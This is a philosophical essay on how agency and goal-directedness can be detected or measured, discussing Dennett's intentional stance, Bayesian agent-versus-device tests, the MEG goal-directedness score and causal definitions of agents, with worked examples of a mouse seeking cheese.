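*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a preprint by Brett Kagan of the company Cortical Labs and colleagues, proposes an architectural condition that applies to systems made of any material. They object that inferring agency from behaviour is circular, because it makes behaviour the mark of agency, and that it confuses mimicry with agency. A behaviourist would deny the circularity and ask what the mimic lacks. Block's lookup table argument supports their conclusion better, because he describes a particular mimic and explains what is wrong with it.

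Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. A Class I system responds only to its present input, apart from outside influences, and has no memory. A Class II system also has memory, but combines past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. If *I* is the input, *R* the response, 𝒯 the rule and ε random error, the simplest Class III system obeys

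$$R_t=\mathcal{T}_t[I_t]+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t)$$

where 𝒢 determines how the rule changes. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

This seems to give the right result for the giant table, which remembers the whole history but never changes its rule. However, the difference between Class II and Class III depends on what we call the rule. If we treat 𝒯 as part of the system's memory and 𝒢 as a fixed rule for updating it, the same system fits the description of Class II. Even thermostats are hard to place. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang bang thermostats", an engineer's name for much the same device, in Class II.

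Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostat switch, an ordinary memristor, and an adaptive memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has previously received. They fed the devices varying signals and compared their inputs with their outputs. The ordinary memristor settled down, but the adaptive one's sensitivity and baseline drifted, and its responses got further out of step with the input, sometimes coming early and sometimes late. These measurements of behaviour don't remove the ambiguity, because a table that listed the adaptive memristor's output for every sequence of inputs would produce exactly the same graphs. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look inside or keep testing until the table ran out.

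## The mouse in the maze and goals attributed because they predict

People usually predict where a robot vacuum cleaner will go next by assuming that it is trying to clean the floor, and so will go round the chair. They don't open it up or test it on every possible history. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his theory of belief and desire on such predictions. He argued that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, then it really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it.

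### Three ways of predicting

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's materials, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and we then have to return to the physical stance.

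When we take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it could have learned, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen good ones. If we assume that the player wants to win, we can rule out most moves without knowing anything about brains or microchips. Because we attribute beliefs and desires together, this approach avoids Chisholm's objection to analytical behaviourism, that a belief shows in behaviour only in combination with a desire.

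For Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires to something must help us predict behaviour that we could not easily have predicted otherwise. Without this requirement, the intentional stance would seem to fit almost anything. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put, and made up the belief and desire to match.

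### Patterns that observers can miss

This seems to make having a mind depend on who is watching. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street by calculating the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict exactly how a broker's fingers will move in ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not understand what had happened unless they saw that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter.

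Dennett had earlier put this differently. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage in which he treats the choice of stance as a practical question that doesn't depend on whether the object "really" has beliefs. By 1981 he wanted to discourage the view that beliefs are only in the eye of the beholder, and admitted that he had sometimes invited it.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what the Martians would miss. He printed rows of dots, ten black and then ten white, so that they formed black bars, and added a different amount of random error to each picture. Each picture has 900 dots, so describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. As errors increase, the list of exceptions grows until mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett calls a pattern real if it allows a shorter description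 of the data than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Dennett's most striking example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by one simple rule about how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these squares into a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised it could predict what it would do by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating the whole grid through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess player is a pattern in the squares, all of which are visible, rather than a further state hidden behind them. Dennett thinks that beliefs are patterns in a similar sense.

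The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also exists in the brain, as sentences in a "language of thought". Dennett thinks that evolution could have shaped many small processes that together produce sensible behaviour, without a sentence in the brain for each belief. He suspects that talking about beliefs and desires makes them seem more like sentences than they are. A customer who orders baked beans does not want any particular number of beans, and would be puzzled if the waiter asked how many.

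Dennett thinks that rich behaviour requires suitable internal workings, so he is not a plain behaviourist either. If we connected a simple thermostat to a water tank, it would regulate the water level instead of the temperature, so its states are hardly about heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Its internal workings would then have to be much more complicated, and we could no longer easily make it control something else.

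But Dennett also says that being a believer is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Two systems with the same policy are equally predictable, so this is still a form of behaviourism about agency, and Block's lookup table would have beliefs for as long as it lasted. Like Levesque's argument, Dennett's point about the inside works only because nobody could build such a table. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far "real patterns" commit Dennett to realism. He proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that translates a system's physical states into the pattern, which would exclude interpretations where the pattern comes mostly from the translation rather than the system.

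### Triangles that seem to chase

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a box with a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Most saw characters who chased, fought and hid, and only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms.

The obvious objection to Dennett is that people adopt the intentional stance whether or not there is an agent. He can reply that what counts is how well the stance predicts behaviour, not how strongly people are inclined to adopt it. But the film is a difficult case for this reply, because the stance predicts the shapes' movements rather well. A viewer who thinks the large triangle is chasing the small one has a fair idea of where the large one will go next.

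If someone could reach into the film and move the small triangle, the prediction would fail, because the large triangle would continue along the same path. A robot that was really chasing the small triangle would turn. So Dennett's test excludes the large triangle only if it also includes predictions about what would happen if things were different. The pattern viewers see is real, but it comes from Heider and Simmel, the agents who arranged the movements, rather than from the triangles.

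### An agent or a device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis specifies directly which outputs follow from which inputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts the outputs that would serve that goal, allowing for some mistakes.

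Let *x* be the inputs that an observer has recorded and *y* the outputs. Each hypothesis gives the outputs a certain probability. Averaging these probabilities over all the device hypotheses, with more weight for those that were more plausible to begin with, gives *M*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *x*), and doing the same for the agent hypotheses gives *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*). If the system is equally likely at the outset to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives

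$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

This is the earlier odds formula with even starting odds. Orseau and colleagues don't need a separate account of non-agents, because they count a system as a device to the extent that device hypotheses explain it better than agent hypotheses do.

Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats the room when the temperature is too low" is about as simple as "it wants to keep the room at the right temperature". AlphaGo's policy network can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system can count as an agent by this standard even if it only reacts to the current board.

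Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the previous move and the kind of square ahead. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of hypothesis assigned to the path, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

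| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the path straight to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient path favours an agent even more strongly, because that balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence, despite the detours. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, but only because the calculation allows just two explanations and both are poor.

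The results also depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal. Without that option, the agent figure would have been 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device. A triangle that patrolled the grid to guard it would probably also count as a device, because guarding was not on the list of goals.

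An unrestricted list causes a different problem, because it would include devices that contain a program for pursuing a goal. Describing an agent as a device would then never take more than a fixed amount of extra information. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This helps, but it makes the line between agents and devices depend partly on how heavily the observer penalises long running times.

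In these trials the experimenter could choose the triangle's moves, so the triangle that went straight to the balloon may have had no more going on inside it than Heider and Simmel's triangle. Orseau and colleagues rightly call the probability subjective and relative to the observer's knowledge. It measures how much better one kind of description works for that observer, so 0.99 does not mean that 99 out of 100 such triangles have a goal inside them.

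### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea of Dennett's but measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They ask how well we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is pursuing a particular utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees the cheese and goes left or right. The utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.

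We need to know how a mouse with this utility function would behave, without assuming that it always succeeds. For each rate of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes as little as possible about the mouse. They then find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and compare it with guessing:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln\pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

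MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy measures randomness. Here *π* is the mouse's actual policy, and Π<sub>*U*</sub> is the set of most-random policies. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is what the mouse knows when it decides, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options it has. 𝔼<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over what the mouse actually does.

With one decision between two directions, this becomes much simpler. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, and a policy in the set does so with probability *q*. The best prediction has *q* = *p*, so

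$$\text{MEG}=\max_{q}\,[\,p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)\,]+\ln 2=\ln 2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, this is

$$0.693-0.095-0.230\approx 0.37$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

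A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because it finds the cheese only half the time. To score well, the mouse has to change direction when the cheese changes sides, so flexible behaviour raises the score. This is true only because the cheese's position varies. If the cheese were always on the right, the mouse that always turns right would get the full 0.69.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time gets the same 0.37 as one that approaches it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They note that one could easily make the score negative for a mouse that does worse than chance. A mouse can score at most 0.69 for a single choice between two options. Scores add up over decisions, so a longer task allows a higher maximum.

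They also tested the measure in a four-by-ten grid, where a simulated agent had to get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while a wind sometimes blew it towards the drop. The best policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal. When they enlarged the goal to run four squares along each of two sides, the best policy scored 18.9, because reaching a bigger target is less impressive. They then had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the same behaviour. Those scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal better fitted its behaviour.

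This measure compares a goal with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare goals with mechanical rules. A toy mouse that just turns towards the smell of cheese scores the full 0.69, even though a device hypothesis might explain its behaviour equally well. Hershberger's chicks would presumably have scored close to the maximum for walking towards stationary food, before he reversed the alley and most of them drove the food away by chasing it. So a high score is good evidence that a system's success is not due to chance, but much weaker evidence that the system knows what its actions achieve.

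### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a score like this describes how well a model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. Several of their objections use altered versions of the maze.

In one maze, there is no cheese, so wandering at random does as well as anything else and every policy has the same expected utility. The set Π<sub>*U*</sub> then contains only the completely random policy, which predicts the mouse no better than guessing does, so every mouse scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any outcome that a system cannot affect. This contradicts Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that the measure makes any system goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. They answer that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so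 all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but only in the sense that none of it is directed at the cheese.

If anything, a score of 0 seems too low. A hungry mouse searching an empty maze may well be looking for cheese, just as the cat at the empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse. We could put cheese in the maze on some trials and score the mouse over all of them. We would again have to decide which dispositions reveal a goal, but this is a more natural test than leaving the mouse in a maze where its actions can make no difference.

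Replacing the mouse with a stone raises the same problem as Dennett's lectern, not a new one. The stone cannot move, so nothing it "chooses" makes a difference and it scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the proof may cover this case.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole is less clear. It replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way the mouse goes. The mouse's choice might lead to different places with the same utility, so they doubt whether the result about outcomes a system cannot affect still applies. They are right that the proof is stated for cases with no causal path from the choice to whatever the utility depends on. But the definition itself also gives 0 here, because all policies have the same expected utility. They say that a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which first estimates what a system is capable of, might help with both the stone and the black hole.

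### Which cheese, and whose maze

The objection about how finely to describe a goal is much harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or to stop another mouse from getting it. If eating the cheese always relieves the mouse's hunger and nothing else does, then "get the cheese" and "relieve hunger" lead to the same behaviour and get the same score. An experimenter can tell these two goals apart by offering the mouse bread, but there will always be further distinctions that nobody has tested.

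The measure can even give the wrong description a higher score. In the grid with the cliff, the simulated agent's policy was the best one for a wide goal, yet a narrower goal scored higher. MacDermott and colleagues admit that the result depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. If the utility function can depend on a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly what it did. They conclude that scoring a language model by the text it produces would not be very informative.

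The mouse may still have a goal. People's goals are also indefinite, as with the customer who has no view about the number of beans. The mouse may want cheese even if there is no fact about whether it wants mozzarella. But we cannot conclude that the utility function with the highest score is what the mouse "really" wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation adds another mouse. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, which may depend on what the other expects the first to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues use diagrams with one decision-maker in an otherwise fixed environment. Methods from game theory can handle several, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially.

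We can still score one mouse by treating the other as part of its environment, as long as the other's policy, including how it reacts, stays the same. The score then applies only to that pairing, and might change if the second mouse learned something. This limitation is manageable for two mice, but it would be serious for a company that wanted to know how an AI system will behave among thousands of people and programs that are all adapting to it. But Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent, so this objection is about how hard goal-directedness is to measure, not whether it exists.

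### Relative but not arbitrary

They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". They are right that the mouse's score depends on the maze, on the outcomes we consider and on what we compare the goal with. But a train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and it is still a fact that the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Once we fix the maze and the utility function, the mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37 whoever does the calculation.

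The same behaviour may also have two good descriptions. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has found the real pattern. Someone who thinks a system has exactly one true goal will find this unsatisfactory. But not every description is good, because someone who bet on a pattern that was not there would lose money.

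Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because so many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour. Yet each network had learned one task and not the other, and testing it on examples of both would probably have revealed which. The experiment therefore shows that there can be a fact about what a system does even when that fact is hard to read from its weights. These networks also only sorted data, so it is doubtful whether they had goals at all.

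Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how their behaviour develops, without attributing mental states to them. This is a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but we still have to predict what the systems will do outside the simulation. MacDermott and colleagues see the same weakness in their own measure, because a utility function that predicts behaviour in one setting may only happen to match the system's true goal there. They suggest deliberately changing the environment, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues do, to see which utility function still predicts the system's behaviour.

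## The mouse that learns the cheese has moved

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. A mouse's record in one maze can't show what it would do if its steps began to lead somewhere else. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price, as long as the firm found out. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop the water as well as a valve would, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

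The new definition requires more than the torpedo's kind of flexibility. When the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, but it applies the same rule to a new sound. To count as an agent, a torpedo whose rudder was connected backwards would have to start steering by the opposite rule.

### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

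$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{left})=(1-p)q+p(1-q)=0.225+0.075=0.30$$

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it's on the left nine times in ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned this should go left. Left also becomes the better choice if the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. The advantage of right over left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so making both changes makes right the better choice again.

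| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The test in the last row would detect a mouse that simply switched sides whenever anything changed. The third row is similar to Hershberger's reversed alley. Most of his chicks kept walking towards the food, so on this test, walking towards it was not a decision they adapted to its consequences.

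### Changing the rules or changing one trial

Kenton and colleagues describe the maze with three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X*, and *U*, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. They pair each one with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for *X* is the slipperiness *p*, the one for *U* is the cheese's distribution *q*, and the one for *D* is the mouse's decision rule.

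Researchers who study causation usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For instance, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. An agent breaks this assumption because its decision rule depends on how the rest of the world works. In the maze, changing *p* or *q* changes the mouse's decision rule.

An experimenter can intervene before or after the mouse has settled on a rule, but only intervening before tests for agency. Suppose the mouse has learned to go right, and the experimenter secretly moves the cheese to the left for a single trial. The mouse goes right and finds nothing. This is a post-policy intervention, and the mouse's failure isn't evidence against its agency because it had no chance to adapt. In a pre-policy intervention, the experimenter changes the odds of the cheese being on each side for all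 trials from then on, gives the mouse time to learn, and then watches which way it goes over many further trials.

### How the procedure finds a decision and a goal

With enough experiments of both kinds, Kenton and colleagues can work out which variables are decisions and which are goals without assuming either in advance. The procedure has three main steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except one variable, change that one, and see whether another responds. Doing this for every pair shows which variables directly affect which. In the maze, the mouse's rule responds both to the ice and to the cheese.
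2. Cut each variable off from whatever it affects, and see whether the rule still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer makes any difference to whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds.
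3. Cut the supposed decision off from its own effects. If the mouse slides left or right at random whatever it chooses, it has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is, and the response should stop.

The variable that still matters after the second step is a goal, and the variable that stops responding in the third step is a decision aimed at that goal. The third step excludes things that respond to a change but not for any purpose. Litmus paper, for example, would turn red in acid even if its colour had no effects.

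Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram under certain assumptions. The main one is that agents always respond to a change with the best rule available. The proof also requires that agents never switch rules without a reason, that the experimenter can impose any mechanism, and that each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent. A robot that shares the goal of the person it helps violates the last assumption, and the procedure wrongly merges the robot and the person into one agent. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

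The proof therefore starts with a system of ideal agents and shows that experiments would reveal them. The claim that agency consists in passing those experiments is a proposed definition, which the proof doesn't establish. We have to judge that definition by how it classifies particular cases.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who had known about the alteration would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

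Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Once engineers freeze such a system's policy, it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

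Including the creation process makes agency very easy to come by, though. A plumber who chose a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. If the thermostat and its designers make up an agent, so do the rock and the plumber, and in both cases only the people adapt. Russell and Norvig's textbook has a better word, "autonomy", for what the thermostat lacks. In a passage quoted in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), they say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. They would still call the thermostat an agent, but the two accounts agree about what it can't do.

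The verdict also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine three people modelling the production of a thermometer. One includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, so the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Another leaves out only the blueprint, so the thermometer becomes the decision. The third leaves out only the readings, so the thermometer becomes the goal. All three descriptions of the same events are reasonable, since someone decided on the blueprint to get a thermometer, and wanted the thermometer to get correct readings.

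In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that we can only measure agency relative to a frame of reference. This is fairly harmless for the thermostat, as long as we say whether the frame includes its designers. It would be misleading to show that the thermostat and its designers together adapt, and then report that the thermostat is an agent.

### Against measuring agency by compression

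Kenton and colleagues object to the method of Orseau and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if a goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour can already be described about as briefly as possible, so mentioning a goal can't make the description shorter. The method also uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify an accidental success as the pursuit of a goal.

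The first objection seems right, and the mouse on the ice is an example. The second is also right, but the rock is a poor example. "It stays where it is" is a very short mechanical description, so Orseau and colleagues would probably classify the rock as a device. Their triangle is a better example, because their method would favour describing it as an agent even if it was following a fixed script and would have gone to the same place without the balloon.

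### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

Engineers usually freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before people use it. The model can still choose left instead of right if it is told in its prompt that the cheese has moved, even though its fixed weights make it look like the trained policy that fails the test. The network that Jane Wang and colleagues trained in 2018 could also adapt through its memory of recent events.

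*Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up by MacDermott, Fox and other members of the same research group, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It borrows four levels from Dennett, in which systems adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, or by learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues think language models probably belong on the highest level, because they learned from human writing during training and people can teach them things in a prompt.

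Whether a model's policy changes depends on what we call the policy. The choice it makes on a given trial changes when the prompt does, but the complete rule that takes any prompt to an answer stays the same while the weights are fixed. Requiring that rule to change would be too strict, because even a mouse's learning can be described by one complete rule.

The more generous reading has a cost, which is that a lookup table can pass. Suppose that each trial shows the mouse where it ended up and whether there was cheese, so that a trial has four possible results. A table that lists a move for every history over twenty trials needs

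$$\sum_{t=0}^{19}4^t=\frac{4^{20}-1}{3}\approx 3.7\times10^{11}$$

entries. Each entry is just "left" or "right", so the whole table would take up about 46 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory card. Block's conversation machine was too big to build, but this one isn't. If the cheese moved after ten trials, the table could list a switch to the left a few trials later, exactly as a clever mouse would switch. An experimenter who used only the results of interventions would have to give the table and the mouse the same verdict.

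Nobody could build the table if the test had two hundred trials instead of twenty, so passing a longer test is better evidence that something is working out its moves. But the definition doesn't mention the test's length. Excluding the small table would require a condition on how the system works, which *Discovering Agents* doesn't provide.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, do add such a condition. They adopt Kenton's definition but also require a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. They grade systems on this, and credit a self-driving car with a model of what steering and braking do, but a language model only with correlations between prompts and responses. They base their doubts about language models partly on studies from 2023, so the low grade may not apply to current models. The condition explicitly requires an inner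 state, and it excludes the lookup table if looking up a move doesn't count as representing its outcome.

There is also some evidence that a frozen model adapts less well than its internal states suggest. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that trained classifiers could read information about a causal mechanism from the internal states of a frozen Qwen language model, but became unreliable once the mechanism changed in a way they had not met before. Results improved when the model made suggestions and a separate memory was updated after each outcome was seen. In that set-up, the system that adapted was the model combined with the memory.

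### What it takes to be aware

Kenton and colleagues require the mouse to be "aware" that the cheese has moved. They explain in a footnote that the mouse could become aware by learning from repeated trials. Awareness then means only that the experimenter has exposed the mouse to enough data for it to adapt. If it meant that the mouse had a belief, as the word suggests, their definition based on experiments would also depend on an inner state.

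Read this way, the condition requires very little internal structure. Imagine a toy mouse with a single rule: repeat the last move if it found cheese, and otherwise switch. When the cheese is mostly on the right, the mouse goes right 70% of the time in the long run. When the cheese is moved so that it is mostly on the left, the mouse goes right only 30% of the time. If the experimenter disconnects the mouse's steering, so that its choices no longer affect where it goes, it chooses each side half the time wherever the cheese is. The mouse therefore passes the tests for a decision, even though it remembers only its last move and the result.

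The toy mouse finds the cheese on 58% of trials, whereas always choosing the better side would find it on 70%. It therefore isn't an ideal agent, and the proof doesn't cover it. But it does adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. By the same standard, a frozen network that played Go brilliantly would not be an agent if it couldn't adapt to a change in the rules. This is odd if the definition is supposed to capture agency as a whole, but it makes more sense if adaptation is one respect in which a system can be more or less of an agent, as MacDermott and Fox's group now hold. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change.

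Treating awareness as exposure also makes it hard to fail the test. Hershberger gave his chicks a hundred trials in the reversed alley, and most still chased their food away. We could conclude that their walking wasn't adapted to its effects, or that a hundred trials weren't enough to make them aware of the change. So an experimenter has to say in advance how much exposure is enough. The experimenter also has to choose the kind of exposure, since a sentence is enough for a person, but a mouse needs trials and many trained networks need more training. That choice already requires some idea of what the system can take in.

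Kenton summarised *Discovering Agents* in a post of the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research (zac_kenton, 2022). In the comments, Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, objected that someone must first say what counts as a policy, and whether the things that shape the policy count as representations of the system's influence on the world. He doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them.

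Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that repeated trials give a natural way to separate the policy from everything else. The ordinary variables describe what happens within a trial, and the mechanisms describe what stays the same across trials. This is a good answer for the mouse, because the experimenter decides when a trial begins, but it helps less with an ant, whose life isn't divided into trials.

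Everitt said that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects its designers' decision. He wanted a further concept of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit agency from whatever made them. People would qualify, because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought the ant probably wouldn't. The examples of the rock and the plumber show why this distinction is needed, though he admitted that his thoughts on it were only half developed.

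### If the outcome were guaranteed

Francis Rhys Ward and others, including two of Kenton's co-authors, MacDermott and Everitt, apply the same approach to intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They start by asking whether a person would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still have one if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

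In mathematical terms, let *π* be the policy an agent chose and *π̂* one it could have chosen instead. The agent intends to cause certain outcomes *Y*, in certain situations *W*, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\!\left[U_{Y_\pi\mid W}\right]$$

and no smaller choice of *Y* and *W* would do. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if someone guaranteed that *Y* would turn out, in the situations *W*, as it does under *π*. *Y* can include several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, though none of these would be enough on its own. Requiring the smallest set keeps out side effects, such as the charity's newsletter.

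The mouse that chooses right expects to succeed 70% of the time, while going left would succeed only 30% of the time. If it were guaranteed the cheese in just those cases where it would have kept its footing and the cheese is on the right (67.5% of the total), going left would succeed 97.5% of the time, and the mouse would no longer have a reason to go right. So it intended to get the cheese in that 67.5% of cases. In another 2.5% of cases, the mouse chooses right, slips to the left and finds the cheese there. These cases are not in the smallest set of situations needed to remove its reason for going right, so the mouse gets the cheese without having intended to get it that way.

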